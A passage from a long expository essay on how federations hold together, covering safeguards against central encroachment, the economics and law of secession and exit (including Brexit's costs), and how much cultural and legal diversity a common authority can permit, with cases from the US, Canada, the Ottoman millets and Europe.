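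A constitution can help by defining in advance what counts as a breach by the center. In the model, units that vote on it before the game begins all want the highest return they can enforce. Afterward, each knows that a smaller return is a breach and that the others know it too. The units still have to enforce the constitution themselves, but they can use it to judge when to act together. A ban on taxing exports is better for this than a rule that the center must act only where necessary, because everyone can see when the center has taxed exports, but the units will disagree about what was necessary. South Carolina stood alone against the tariff in 1832 partly because the constitution didn't clearly forbid a tariff meant to protect industry.

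The center can also divide the units by treating them differently. A unit that can leave freely might get 0.9 back, while a neighbor with an exit cost of 5 gets 0.45. The favored unit has little reason to risk its terms by defending its neighbor, unless the units have agreed to treat a breach against one as a breach against all.

### Why each safeguard fails alone

The threat to break up the union is a poor deterrent to small encroachments. If the central government takes over the licensing of dentists, no province will secede, and the central government may then take over the licensing of nurses too. In *The Robust Federation*, Bednar (2009) looks for milder restraints that can work alongside this threat. Her safeguards include retaliation between governments, the structure of the central government, political parties, courts and the public.

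A state can retaliate without leaving the federation, by withholding money or no longer enforcing a federal law. In her chapter *The Safeguards of Federalism* (2008), Bednar argues that retaliation is too damaging to use against frequent minor breaches, and that threats can escalate until every government is refusing to cooperate with the others.

Structural safeguards give the units a say in the central government, as the German Länder have in the Bundesrat. They can stop a law before it does damage, but they protect the units only as a group, so a majority of units can still vote to take something from the rest. Party ties can restrain national politicians who need local allies, but they do little when one party's leaders control political careers at both levels of government.

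Madison relied on the public to punish a government that went too far. In *Credit Assignment and Federal Encroachment*, Bednar doubts that voters will do this, because they judge results and seldom ask which government had the right to act. In her example, voters will reelect a president who scores at least 8. The tasks the constitution assigns to the center would bring a fairly certain 7. Taking over a state task would bring only 4 on average, but its results are less predictable, and the president might share the credit for a capable governor's work. A president heading for defeat may therefore do better by encroaching, even though the states would do the job better. Voters who judge only by results can thus encourage encroachment as well as deter it.

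Bednar takes this as a reason to let courts enforce the boundary between federal and state power. In 1992 the US Supreme Court struck down part of a federal law that made states take ownership of their radioactive waste, partly because voters might have blamed state officials for a decision Congress had made. Bednar's *Constitutional Systems Theory* (2013) discusses the possibility that judges stay independent only where parties compete for power. A party that expects to lose office someday has a reason to want neutral judges. Where one party dominates, a court that serves the center can be worse than no court, because it makes encroachments look lawful and hides a political dispute that would otherwise be open.

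### How safeguards combine

Bednar argues that safeguards can make up for each other's weaknesses because they respond to different breaches, carry punishments of different severity and fail in different circumstances. A court can deal with small breaches with little disruption. If the center ignores the court, the judgment clearly signals to voters and other units that something is wrong, much as a constitution does in de Figueiredo and Weingast's model. The possibility of serious retaliation gives the center a reason to obey the court.

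Franklin Roosevelt's attempt to enlarge the Supreme Court shows how one safeguard can protect another. He had just won 46 of the 48 states when he asked Congress in February 1937 for the power to appoint up to six more justices. His party held more than three-quarters of the Senate, but many Democrats opposed the plan and the public was at best divided. In July the Senate sent the plan back to committee, and the Court kept its nine members. But by then the Court had begun to uphold Roosevelt's economic laws, so the plan's defeat did more to protect the independence of the judges than the powers of the states.

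Adding safeguards catches more breaches but also raises more false alarms. Suppose three safeguards each catch half of all breaches, and their errors are independent. Together they will catch seven in eight. But if each also wrongly reacts to a tenth of the center's lawful acts, at least one will object to about 27 percent of those acts. In her chapter *Redundancy* (2008), Bednar warns that a union that punishes too often becomes less attractive than independence. She also wants the boundary to be able to move when circumstances change, and too many safeguards can prevent that. Schnabel adds another safeguard, regular negotiation between governments, which might settle some disputes before anyone resorts to punishment.

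The benefit also shrinks if the safeguards fail for the same reason. *Can federalism constrain authoritarianism?* (2026) argues that units offer little resistance when they depend on the center's money, or when the center has captured the courts or controls local elections. They can then end up carrying out the center's orders. One ruling party might create all of these conditions within a few years, and five safeguards would then protect no better than one. *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia* applies the model of the two dilemmas to Russia and suggests that when the center becomes too strong, it takes more from the regions and they no longer benefit from taking part in the bargain.

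### Federations with one dominant region

The relative size of the units also affects whether a federation survives. In *Divided We Stand* (2004), the political scientist Henry Hale asked why the Soviet Union collapsed when Russia, also a multiethnic federation, did not. He compared ethnofederal states, in which at least some units are homelands for particular ethnic groups. Every state in his survey that collapsed had what he calls a core ethnic region, a single unit with far more people than any other.

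Hale thinks a core region can become a rival to the central government. The Russian republic had about half of the Soviet Union's people. In 1991 its president, Boris Yeltsin, could claim to have been elected by them, unlike the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev. Yeltsin's government took over Soviet ministries and revenue. A core region also frightens the smaller units, and its people can easily imagine it as a separate country. Within Russia, ethnic Russians live mostly in dozens of separate provinces, none large enough to become such a rival.

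The pattern is striking, but it rests on few collapses, and three of them (the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia) came within about two years as communist rule ended. A core region doesn't make collapse inevitable. Flanders has well over half of Belgium's people, and Belgium is still one country.

Nigeria has been a federation of a few large regions and, later, of many small states. At independence in 1960, its Northern Region had more than half of the population, and politicians elsewhere feared that the north would rule permanently. The army overthrew the federal government in January 1966. In May 1967 a military government divided the four regions into twelve states, days before the southeast declared independence as Biafra and a civil war began. Nigeria now has 36 states, and none has come close to leaving since Biafra's defeat in 1970. But most of them depend heavily on oil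 revenue that the federal government collects, and they are much less able to resist that government than the old regions were. Breaking up the regions made the federation less likely to collapse, but it also made the states easier to absorb. Violence within the federation has continued. Filippov and colleagues report that ethnic and religious clashes killed more than 10,000 people in the three years after military rule ended in 1999.

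### An enemy, an exit or joint resistance

An outside enemy makes common defense more valuable, which the model represents as a larger θ. If θ rises from 2 to 3 while the exit cost is 5, a unit that gets 0.45 back gains 0.35 per period instead of losing 0.1. But θ does not appear in the formula for the most that units can enforce, so an enemy makes a poor bargain worth keeping without making the center more generous. When the danger passes, the unit starts losing again and stays only because leaving would be worse. Riker's founding bargain needs an enemy or a prospect of conquest, but other gains can also motivate a union, as a common market does in the European Union.

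An easy exit matters most to units that have no other way to punish the center. Units that do have another way can stay and all stop paying. If the center can't force them to pay, it gains only one period's revenue from a breach, so the units can hold it to 0.9 however hard it is to leave. To do this, they need their own tax collectors and officials, probably some police who will side with them, and enough agreement about what counts as a breach that the center cannot buy them off one at a time.

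Parties, courts and elections can protect a federation even when it has no external enemy and its members have no way to leave, and in ordinary times they provide most of the protection. But they restrain a central government only if it leaves office when it loses an election and obeys court rulings it dislikes. If it does neither, and leaving would do the member units too much harm, their remaining protection is the ability to jointly refuse to comply.

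## What leaving can and cannot protect

People can leave a government without their political unit seceding. A family that moves from Ohio to Texas escapes Ohio's laws but not federal law. If enough families follow, Ohio's government has a reason to change, but the federal government does not. Someone who emigrates to another country escapes both governments. A state that seceded would take its land and taxes out of federal control. *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation*, recounting the philosopher Allen Buchanan's distinction between emigration and secession, explains that emigrants dispute only the state's authority to control who leaves, while secessionists want to leave its authority without moving. This helps explain why governments that let people leave freely will still fight to keep land.

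### Voting with their feet

In the 1950s the economists Richard Musgrave and Paul Samuelson argued that no market could reveal how much people want a public good such as defense, because anyone who admits to wanting it may have to pay for it. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, replied that this was true of federal spending but not necessarily of local spending. Someone moving out of a city can choose among suburbs with different schools, beaches and taxes, and the choice reveals what that person wants.

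Tiebout's model makes seven assumptions. People move to whichever town suits them best, they know what each one offers, and they have many to choose from. Nobody needs to live near a job, because everyone lives on dividends. One town's services neither help nor harm its neighbors. Each town has an ideal size, set by something it can't expand, and tries to reach that size and stay there. In his example, 13,000 residents need 500 yards of beach, so a town with 600 yards cannot take in twice as many.

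No real place meets all seven, but competition may not require everyone to move. The economist James Buchanan (1995), in *Federalism and Individual Sovereignty*, argues that a few people who would leave can protect many who never consider it. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* supports this with a survey of more than 500 households, which suggests that a group of well-informed movers may be enough. But a town competing for these movers will offer what they want, which may be of little use to poorer residents who can't leave.

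Fischel (2006), in *The Tiebout Model at Fifty*, credits Wallace Oates with giving the theory empirical content. In 1969 Oates found that houses in 53 New Jersey towns sold for more where schools spent more and for less where property taxes were higher, so buyers were taking both into account. In 2003 Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf tested a stronger implication, that if people sort themselves mainly by local policy, communities should have grown less alike as moving became cheaper. They found that American towns and counties had instead grown more alike since the nineteenth century. Local policy evidently affects where people live, but other things seem to matter more.

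### Tax competition

Tiebout's article supports tax competition less well than its reputation suggests. Tiebout's residents use the services of the town they choose, whereas a company can book its profits in a low-tax country while its staff use roads and schools elsewhere. The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax competition, nonetheless calls the article arguably the main intellectual foundation for such competition. Critics fear a race to the bottom, in which governments keep cutting taxes or standards to attract business until all provide less than their voters want.

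Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano found in 2008 that rich countries without strict capital controls followed each other's cuts in tax rates on company profits, and that the average rate dropped from nearly 50 percent in the early 1980s to under 35 percent by 2001. Revenue from these taxes held up as a share of national income, partly because governments also removed deductions. There is less evidence that competition weakens environmental standards. John List and Shelby Gerking found no general decline in American environmental quality after the Reagan administration gave the states more control in the 1980s.

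American estate taxes show how a center can turn this competition off and on. In 1924 Florida banned inheritance taxes in its constitution to attract the rich. Congress responded in 1926 by letting estates credit state death taxes against up to 80 percent of their federal bill. States could then tax estates up to that limit at no extra cost to the heirs, so moving to Florida saved little. Congress phased the credit out between 2002 and 2005, and many states let their taxes lapse. Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson report in *Taxing Billionaires* that the number of the 400 richest Americans living in states with an estate tax then fell by about 35 percent relative to other states. Most of those states would still gain more from the tax than they lost in income tax when billionaires left.

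### The people who stay

Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that leaving can weaken protest, which he called voice. His example was Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad despite competition from trucks because the customers most likely to complain had switched to them and the state covered the railways' losses. Likewise, when a province has bad schools, the parents who would have fought to improve them may be the first to leave. A government that fears protest more than lost revenue may welcome such departures. In 1980 Cuba let about 125,000 people sail to the United States from the port of Mariel.

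Hirschman revised the argument in 1993 after studying East Germany. For decades, departures to the West had weakened the opposition. But when thousands left through Hungary in 1989, people who had stayed began to demonstrate, some chanting "We're staying here." The sudden exodus showed people how many others were unhappy. A slow loss of critics doesn't reveal this, so it seems more likely to weaken protest.

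### The threat to secede

James Buchanan and Roger Faith argued in 1987 that the threat of secession limits how much a ruling majority can tax everyone else. They called secession "internal exit" because people leave the government without leaving home. Suppose a region could provide for itself, at a cost of 18 a year, the services it now gets from the center. If separation were free, the region would leave whenever its tax rose above 18. If separation cost the equivalent of 5 a year, the center could charge up to 23. Rota Graziosi (2003), in *The theory of `Internal Exit', a comment on Buchanan and Faith (1987)*, points out that they ignored the effect of separation on markets and private incomes. If a new border also cost the region 4 a year in lost income, the limit would rise to 27.

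The threat of leaving sometimes wins concessions. Two days before Scotland's independence referendum in 2014, the leaders of the three main British parties promised the Scottish Parliament more powers. Scotland voted to stay, and in 2016 Westminster let it set income tax rates on earnings.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1991) warns in *Constitutionalism and Secession* that a constitutional right to secede would invite blackmail, discourage compromise and raise the stakes of everyday politics. A threat to leave is strong when a region would do well alone, whether or not it has a fair complaint. An oil-rich province could use the threat to stop the center from robbing it, or to avoid paying for poorer provinces' hospitals.

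Leventoglu, Vanberg and Waggoner (2025), in *Federalism, political imbalance, and the right to secession*, reply that some unions could not form without a right to secede. In their model, two states each produce 10 alone and 30 together. Whichever state controls the federal government proposes how to divide the 30. The other can only accept or refuse, and refusal leaves each with 5, so the state in control offers 5 and keeps 25. The larger state is in control four-fifths of the time, so the smaller state would average 9 and prefers to stay independent. If either state can leave at a one-time loss of 3, and both value each period 0.9 times as much as the one before, the larger state must offer about 6.3 to keep its partner. The smaller state's average then rises to just over 10, and it will join. The larger state gains too, because without the right to leave, the smaller state could not rely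 on its promise to be generous.

This answers Sunstein where a weak unit faces a dominant one, but the weak unit must believe that the others would let it leave. Leventoglu and colleagues count only four national constitutions that explicitly allow secession, whereas 60 percent of the treaties in a sample they cite had an exit clause. Minorities insisted on a right to secede when Burma wrote a constitution in the 1940s and when Ethiopia wrote one in the 1990s. Burma's army seized power in 1962, while leaders in the Shan region were pressing for more autonomy. No region has used the secession clauses to leave either country.

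### American, Canadian and European law

The secessionists of 1861 treated the United States Constitution as a kind of treaty from which a state could withdraw, as FindLaw explains. The Supreme Court rejected this view in *Texas v. White* (1869), after the Civil War had already settled the matter by force. Texas was suing to recover bonds that its Confederate government had sold, and could bring the case only if it was still a state. The Court held that Texas had never left the Union, because the Constitution created "an indestructible Union, composed of indestructible States." It said a state could leave only by revolution or with the consent of the other states.

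Quebec's voters rejected independence by 50.6 to 49.4 percent in 1995, so secession was still a real possibility when Canada's Supreme Court ruled on it in the *Secession Reference* of 1998. The court found no right to leave unilaterally, but held that a clear majority on a clear question would oblige the rest of Canada to negotiate. It left politicians to decide what counted as clear. In 2000 Parliament gave that decision to the federal House of Commons, and Quebec responded with a law under which 50 percent plus one vote is enough.

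Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union lets a member decide on its own to leave. Once it gives notice, its membership ends after two years unless a withdrawal agreement takes effect on another date or every government agrees to more time. If negotiations fail, the member still leaves, whereas Quebec would legally remain a province of Canada. A member can also cancel its notice before it leaves, as the Court of Justice held in 2018.

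A constitution that is silent or ambiguous about secession may be worse than one that clearly allows or forbids it. Ginsburg (2019), in work with Mila Versteeg, found that ambiguous constitutions let secessionist movements gather support and were associated with more violence, but did not improve the movements' chances of success. Catalonia and Iraqi Kurdistan, which both held disputed referendums in 2017, fit this pattern. However, countries with bitter regional conflicts may also be unable to agree on a clear rule, so the ambiguity could be partly a result of the conflict.

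### What Brexit cost

Nobody used force to keep the United Kingdom in the EU, but leaving was still expensive. *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by the end of 2025 Brexit had reduced British GDP by 6 to 8 percent and investment by 12 to 13 percent. According to NBER's *Measuring Brexit's Economic Toll on the United Kingdom* (2026), the estimate of about 8 percent comes from comparing the UK with 33 other countries, and the estimate of about 6 percent from comparing British firms with more and less exposure to the EU. Forecasts made around the 2016 referendum averaged a GDP loss of about 4 percent. European Central Bank analysts put the loss in GDP per head over 2021–2025 at 7.5 percent, according to Kommersant's *Выход Великобритании из ЕС сократил темпы роста ее экономики на 7,5%* (2026).

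The economist Julian Jessop, in *What the NBER gets wrong on the 'Economic Impact of Brexit'*, calls the Bloom study "light on common sense" and thinks British trade has held up much better than official forecasters feared. The pandemic and the energy crisis make comparisons with other countries uncertain. The comparison between firms is less affected, because both groups of firms faced the same shocks, and it still shows a large loss.

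Springford and Spisak (2026), in *The costs of separation*, estimate that British exports to the EU are about 12 percent lower than they would have been without Brexit, and imports about 16 percent lower, mostly because Britain left the single market. Much of the exit cost therefore came from losing what membership had provided. That fits Rota Graziosi's correction, and it means a union becomes harder to leave as it becomes more useful. It may also explain why the threat to leave won David Cameron only modest concessions from the other governments before the referendum, such as temporary limits on benefits for newly arrived EU workers.

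Returning is harder than leaving, because every member has to agree. The Irish Times' *British PM Andy Burnham raises prospect of UK rejoining European Union* (2026) reports that the prime minister raised the possibility of rejoining after the next election. According to EconoTimes' *Burnham Rules Out Immediate UK Rejoin in Brexit Trade Reset* (2026), the trade package his government agreed with the EU that November excluded any immediate return, even to the customs union.

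### When an easier exit makes a union worse

In de Figueiredo and Weingast's model, units that can leave easily get more from the center. Bednar's *Valuing Exit Options* (2006) shows how an easier exit can instead make every member worse off. As in her earlier model, governments keep the rules for fear of retaliation. In this one, they can't tell exactly who has cheated, so they retaliate whenever results are bad enough, which sometimes happens through bad luck. Retaliation hurts everyone while it lasts, and a government with somewhere else to go may leave rather than endure it. The union can therefore use only punishments mild enough that its members will stay.

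Milder punishments mean more cheating. In Bednar's numerical example, three governments face a penalty of 2, and each holds back a ninth of what it owes. By her formula, halving the penalty doubles that share to two-ninths.

Suppose membership in a well-run union is worth 100 to each government in ordinary times but only 70 when a harsh round of retaliation begins. Suppose also that no workable system of punishment could raise the lower figure above 80. The effect of being able to leave then depends on how much leaving is worth.

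| Value of leaving | Effect |
|---|---|
| Below 70 | Nobody leaves, and the union works as well as it can |
| 70 to 80 | The union survives with milder punishments, more cheating and less benefit for everyone |
| 80 to 100 | No stable union is possible, although every member would gain from one |
| Above 100 | Members stay out or leave, and are better off |

Bednar concludes that members who would be better off in a thriving union than outside it should agree to make leaving as unattractive as possible. Drawing on Chen and Ordeshook (1994), Bednar suggests that a constitutional ban on secession might help, because it can lead members to expect that the others will punish anyone who tries to leave.

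Her advice makes sense if the members mainly need protection from each other's cheating. All the governments in her model are alike, and none can seize what the others contribute, whereas the center in de Figueiredo and Weingast's model can. A member would therefore like exit to be hard when its neighbors are the problem and easy when the center is, but it has to choose one arrangement before it knows which danger it will face.

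### A center with nothing outside it

Free movement among a singleton's provinces would restrain the provinces but not the center, which would tax people wherever they went. James Buchanan's ideal federation has the same weakness. Its center restrains the states by guaranteeing free movement among them, but only a constitution restrains the center. Buchanan thought the American Civil War had permanently removed secession as a check on the federal government.

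Movement can still affect a center whose revenue or support depends on where people live. If high taxes drove skilled workers from a rich province to one where they produced less, the center's income would fall too, and it might press the rich province to lower its taxes. Seats in the US House of Representatives follow population, so migration can change which party governs. These effects give the center a reason to care about where people live, but not necessarily a reason to take less from them. A center that can change the tax or election laws can also make itself less dependent on where people live.

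Buchanan also describes "virtual exit," in which people who cannot leave learn from seeing how others live. He thinks seeing life in Western Europe was critical to the revolutions of 1989, and asks how much safer the communist governments would have been if all of Europe had been communist. Under a singleton, people could still compare one province with another, but they could not see how anyone lived under a different central authority.

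A colony on Mars could bring back emigration, rivalry and a foreign example, but only if the government on Earth could not control it or chose not to. Otherwise, Mars would be another province. Under Bostrom's definition, a world government with an independent colony within reach is not a singleton. A world government determined to stay supreme would have good reason to stop settlers from leaving or keep control of whatever they built.

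A colony too far away for either side to affect the other would be compatible with a singleton on Earth. The colonists would be free of the singleton, but the people they left behind could not follow them, trade with them or learn how they lived. If the most dissatisfied people left first, as Hirschman's argument suggests, their departure would also weaken opposition on Earth.

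## How much cultural difference a common authority can permit

People who cannot leave a central authority's territory may still have a choice among very different communities within it. How different those communities can be depends on what the authority guarantees to each person. If it guarantees nothing, it abandons a girl whose parents won't let her learn to read, or a man whose village treats him as property. But every guarantee rules out some way of living. A right to schooling rules out communities that keep books from their children, and a right to choose a spouse rules out communities where parents arrange marriages without their children's consent.

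Kukathas (2001), a libertarian political theorist, illustrates the problem with two imaginary societies. In the Federation of Liberty, communities' only duty to each other is not to attack. A community doesn't have to return runaways, but outsiders may not break in to free its captives, so even slavery could survive. In the Union of Liberty, every community must respect its members' freedom unless they have agreed to give it up. The Union therefore needs a court with the final word on what freedom requires, and Kukathas expects the most powerful groups to capture it.

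He thinks libertarians have to choose one or the other, and he prefers the Federation, because a power strong enough to protect freedom everywhere might not protect it. He points out that the United States constitution, the most libertarian the world had known, tolerated slavery. But it also took a strong central government to end slavery there. He seems partly right that no middle course exists, since even a single guarantee needs someone to enforce it. Still, a court that can rule only on slavery and the right to leave is less worth capturing than one that can rule on everything, at least until its powers grow.

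### Three frameworks that rely on leaving

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) denied that any one society could be best for everyone and proposed a framework in which people could found whatever communities they liked. Communities within this libertarian framework need not be libertarian themselves and could ban books or make members share all their property. A member who disliked a rule could leave but could not demand an exemption. Nozick saw that leaving is harder than not joining, especially when a community changes around someone who has spent a lifetime there. His remedy is for people to negotiate compensation before they join. Children can't do that, and he says only that they must somehow learn what alternatives exist.

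In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Kukathas describes a free society as overlapping jurisdictions with no hierarchy among them. Most liberals think a free society needs freedom to associate and to leave. Kukathas is unusual in thinking that these freedoms are also enough, as Norton explains in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2021). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010), Kukathas would tolerate communities that leave children illiterate, enforce arranged marriages, refuse conventional medicine and inflict cruel punishments.

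In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a wizard who gives an island to any group of like-minded people. Conservative Christians, lesbian separatists and people who want to lose weight each set up their own community, under a central government called UniGov.

| Task | Nozick | Kukathas | Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop attacks between communities | The center prevents them | The rules forbid them, but no authority is supreme | UniGov has the only army for this |
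| Deal with other conflicts | The center judges those that communities can't settle peacefully | Several authorities, none with the final word | UniGov stops pollution and other harm that crosses borders |
| Let members leave | The center enforces the right | Nobody has to return a runaway, but nobody may free captives by force | UniGov provides free transport and punishes any coercion |
| Inform children | Necessary, but the method is open | No duty | UniGov teaches a compulsory class and limits how parents may raise children |
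| Keep out unwanted media | Not discussed | Communities may block broadcasts | UniGov forbids communities to send each other unwanted media |
| Recover the cost of educating people who leave | Left open | No duty | UniGov may tax them more |

UniGov would have to do a good deal, although Alexander says that it "does very very little." A 15-year-old in a strict community may want to leave, so UniGov needs an office she can reach and officers who can enter the community if she never arrives. If her parents warned her that she would never see her sisters again, a judge has to decide whether that was coercion. If she has a baby, the judge also has to decide who keeps it. The compulsory class requires a register of every child and an official view of which beliefs amount to brainwashing. The power over pollution can extend to farming, transport and energy, and the power over media requires some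 control of every channel between islands.

Most of these tasks are defined by their purpose and not limited to a fixed subject, like the EU's power over its internal market. UniGov would need roughly the abilities of a modern state, and the islands' freedom would depend on how narrowly its officials read their duties. Nozick sets aside the question of how to control such an authority, saying he has nothing special to add to the literature on federations and checks and balances.

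Alexander also doubts that people would leave often enough to discipline their communities, since jobs, friends and family keep most of them where they are. He still thinks the ability to leave is well worth having.

### Women, children and dissenters

In *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, Okin (1998) objects that defenders of group autonomy overlook what happens inside families. Kukathas would have a liberal state annul a forced marriage if the bride asked, but would otherwise let a community try to live by its customs. Okin replies that a family has many ways to keep a daughter from asking. In one of her cases, an Iraqi immigrant in the American Midwest married his daughters, aged thirteen and fourteen, to two friends in their late twenties. The authorities found out in 1996 only because one girl ran away and her father asked the police to find her.

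Schooling can also make the right to leave worthless. Okin describes heavily state-subsidized ultra-Orthodox schools in Israel that taught boys almost no secular subjects beyond elementary arithmetic. A boy with no gift for religious study could legally leave but would have little preparation for any other life. In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), she argues that women often have the most need to leave and the least ability to do so, since they tend to have less schooling, marry younger and grow up believing that they should obey.

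The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka tries to protect minorities without giving their leaders this much power. According to the Carnegie Council's *A Conversation with Will Kymlicka on the Challenges of Multiculturalism* (2014), he was disturbed to hear Charles Taylor and Ronald Dworkin agree that liberal equality was incompatible with collective rights for the Québécois and Aboriginal peoples. He answers that people need a secure culture to choose how to live, and that minority members can lose theirs through no choice of their own. He therefore defends "external protections" against the larger society, such as land or language rights, but rejects "internal restrictions" on a group's own members. However, he thinks the state should not normally force national minorities, such as Indigenous peoples, to become liberal.

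Critics attack Kymlicka's position from both sides. Okin says that almost no culture would pass his test against sex discrimination if he applied it inside the home. Deveaux argues that a defense based on personal autonomy cannot accommodate groups that don't value it. Kymlicka's distinction is useful for judging a rule, but it doesn't settle who may change the rule.

Many replies to Okin concern that second problem. The political theorist Jeff Spinner-Halev argues that a state that has oppressed a group is badly placed to force reform on it, except to prevent serious physical harm. Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, calls it "impractical, dangerous, and counterproductive" to make minorities reform before they can have group rights. He notes that some Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands wore headscarves both to reassure their parents and to show boys at school how they wanted to be treated.

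Studies of France's restrictions on headscarves in state schools conflict. Aala Abdelgadir and Vasiliki Fouka found in 2020 that the 2004 ban had reduced the number of Muslim girls who completed secondary school. Éric Maurin and Nicolás Navarrete found that earlier restrictions, from 1994, had improved Muslim girls' results. So it is hard to say even whether such a rule helps the people it is meant to protect.

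### The Amish and the Santa Clara Pueblo

In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents withdraw their children from school after eighth grade, although state law required attendance until sixteen. The parents feared that high school would draw their children into a competitive and worldly life. The Court was impressed by the Amish record of supporting themselves and thought a year or two less of school would do little harm.

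Justice William Douglas objected in a partial dissent that only one of the three children had testified to sharing her parents' view. A child who wanted to become a pianist or an astronaut, he wrote, might have to break with the Amish tradition. By most estimates, more than four-fifths of Amish children eventually join the church. They may like the life, or their schooling may have prepared them for no other. Alexander's compulsory class would give them better information, but it would also expose them to much of what their parents were trying to avoid.

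In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), Julia Martinez sued her tribe, the Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico, under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which requires tribes to give everyone equal protection of their laws. She wanted to stay in the Pueblo but objected to a 1939 rule that let men who married outsiders pass membership on to their children and denied this to women. Because she had married a Navajo man, her children could not vote in the Pueblo or inherit her home, though they had grown up there and spoke its language.

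The Supreme Court ruled against Martinez without deciding whether the rule was discriminatory. It held that Congress had let federal courts hear claims under the act only from people in tribal custody and left other disputes to the tribes. The right to leave did not help her, because leaving would have meant giving up the membership she was trying to secure for her children.

The federal government was already involved in the Pueblo's self-government, however, because it had encouraged tribes to write constitutions in the 1930s. The Pueblo adopted one in 1935. Before then, it had dealt with the few mixed marriages case by case. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, argues that theorists have overlooked how the state itself helps make women vulnerable within minorities, and so have missed remedies other than intervening or staying out. Self-government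 did eventually allow reform, as the Pueblo's members voted to change the rule in 2012, 34 years after Martinez lost.

### Arrangements that states have tried

The Ottoman Empire let its Orthodox, Armenian and Jewish communities run their own schools and their own courts for marriage and inheritance. These communities later became known as millets, and the system took a uniform shape only in the nineteenth century. Kymlicka called it, in effect, a federation of theocracies. It protected religions that many European states would have suppressed, although non-Muslims paid extra taxes and had a lower legal status.

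The Ottoman millet system failed dissenters in particular. In 1846 the Armenian patriarch excommunicated Protestant converts, many of whom lost their homes and trades. Their position improved after the sultan, under British pressure, recognized Protestants as a separate community in 1847. A rival court could also help people who didn't want to leave their religion. Christian and Jewish women sometimes used Islamic courts to get a divorce or an inheritance that their own clergy would have refused. But the communities had no defense against the central government, which began to deport and kill its Armenian subjects in 1915.

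Quebec has much stronger protection. It keeps its own civil law, and a clause in Canada's constitution lets any legislature override certain rights for five years at a time. Quebec's 1977 language charter requires most immigrants' children to attend French schools. Among students whose first language was neither English nor French, the share in French schools rose from about a fifth in 1976 to nearly nine-tenths forty years later. French has survived as the province's common language, partly through rules that disadvantage English speakers and immigrants.

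Most French-speaking parents also lost a choice, because they cannot send their children to publicly funded English schools. The rule is both an external protection and an internal restriction, which supports Halley's doubts in *Culture Constrains* about how neatly Kymlicka's categories separate. Quebec used the override again in 2019 to bar teachers, police officers and some other public employees from wearing religious symbols at work. The override protects Canada's French-speaking minority, but it has also let that minority's government restrict other minorities within Quebec.

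Canada's treatment of Indigenous women shows that a central government can be the source of discrimination. For more than a century, federal law took Indian status away from women who married men without it, but not from men who married women without it. Sandra Lovelace, a Maliseet woman, complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which found in 1981 that Canada had violated her right to live in her community. Parliament changed the law in 1985.

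In 2024 Canada's Supreme Court considered a rule of the self-governing Vuntut Gwitchin First Nation that its councillors must live in the remote village of Old Crow. Cindy Dickson wanted to serve while living about 800 kilometers away, where her son could get medical care. The Court held that the Canadian Charter of Rights binds the First Nation's government and that the rule limited her right to equality, but it upheld the rule under a clause protecting Indigenous rights. The nation could therefore keep requiring its leaders to live on its land, which meant Dickson could not serve while living elsewhere.

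The European Court of Human Rights gives governments some latitude, called the "margin of appreciation," in how they apply the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Handyside* (1976), it let Britain suppress a schoolbook that gave frank advice about sex and was on sale in other countries, reasoning that Europe had no uniform conception of morals. The margin usually narrows when most countries come to agree on an issue. The court let Britain refuse to change a transsexual man's birth certificate in 1986, but ruled against Britain on the same issue in 2002, citing a continuing international trend toward legal recognition.

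The margin belongs to governments, so it can protect a country's differences from its neighbors while letting that country restrict its own minorities. In 2014 the court upheld France's ban on covering the face in public, accepting that France could protect "living together." The woman who brought the case said she wore the veil by choice.

### How a floor of rights rises

A central authority that intends to enforce only a few basic rights may find it hard to stop there. In a passage quoted on the blog jeremiah820 (2018), Alexander imagines all cultures agreeing to ban slavery and eye-gouging but otherwise leave each other alone. He predicts that somebody would propose an addition within two minutes.

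The United States took more than a century to apply most of the Bill of Rights, the first ten amendments to the Constitution, to the states. The amendments originally bound only the federal government, and Massachusetts taxed people to support churches until 1833. In 1868 the Fourteenth Amendment forbade states to take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. The Supreme Court gradually read most of the earlier rights into that phrase, a process lawyers call incorporation. It applied free speech to the states in 1925, the free exercise of religion in 1940, the right of poor defendants facing serious charges to a lawyer in 1963, and jury trial for serious crimes in 1968. It added the right to own guns in 2010 and unanimous criminal verdicts in 2020. Only a few clauses, such as the right to a grand jury, still don't bind the states.

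Each step made the next easier to defend. Once states had to give fair trials, for example, the natural next question was whether a trial without a lawyer could be fair. Many states also wanted to raise the national minimum of rights, and conservatives and liberals each found rights they wanted everyone to have. In the 1963 case, 22 states asked the Court to require lawyers, and only two supported Florida in opposing it. In 2010, 38 states supported applying the right to own guns to state and local governments, which overrode a handgun ban in Chicago.

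The Court can also lower the floor of rights that every state must respect. In 2022 it returned abortion to the states after protecting it as a constitutional right for nearly fifty years. Removing a right listed in the Bill of Rights would be much harder, because abortion was never mentioned there.

Incorporation made the states more alike but protected some differences within them. The Court's 1962 ban on official prayers in public schools ended a practice that many local majorities wanted. But the Amish could use the First Amendment against Wisconsin only because the Court had applied it to the states.

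### Growing alike without orders

Common markets and media can reduce differences even when nobody imposes a rule. In a 2022 study of more than 6,500 languages, Lindell Bromham and colleagues found that languages were more endangered where there were more roads and more years of schooling, though contact with neighboring languages was not itself a threat. Roads probably matter because they bring in the language of trade and government and take young people to the cities. Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea found in 2012 that Brazilian women had fewer children in places that received a television network whose soap operas showed small families, even though no government had told them to have fewer.

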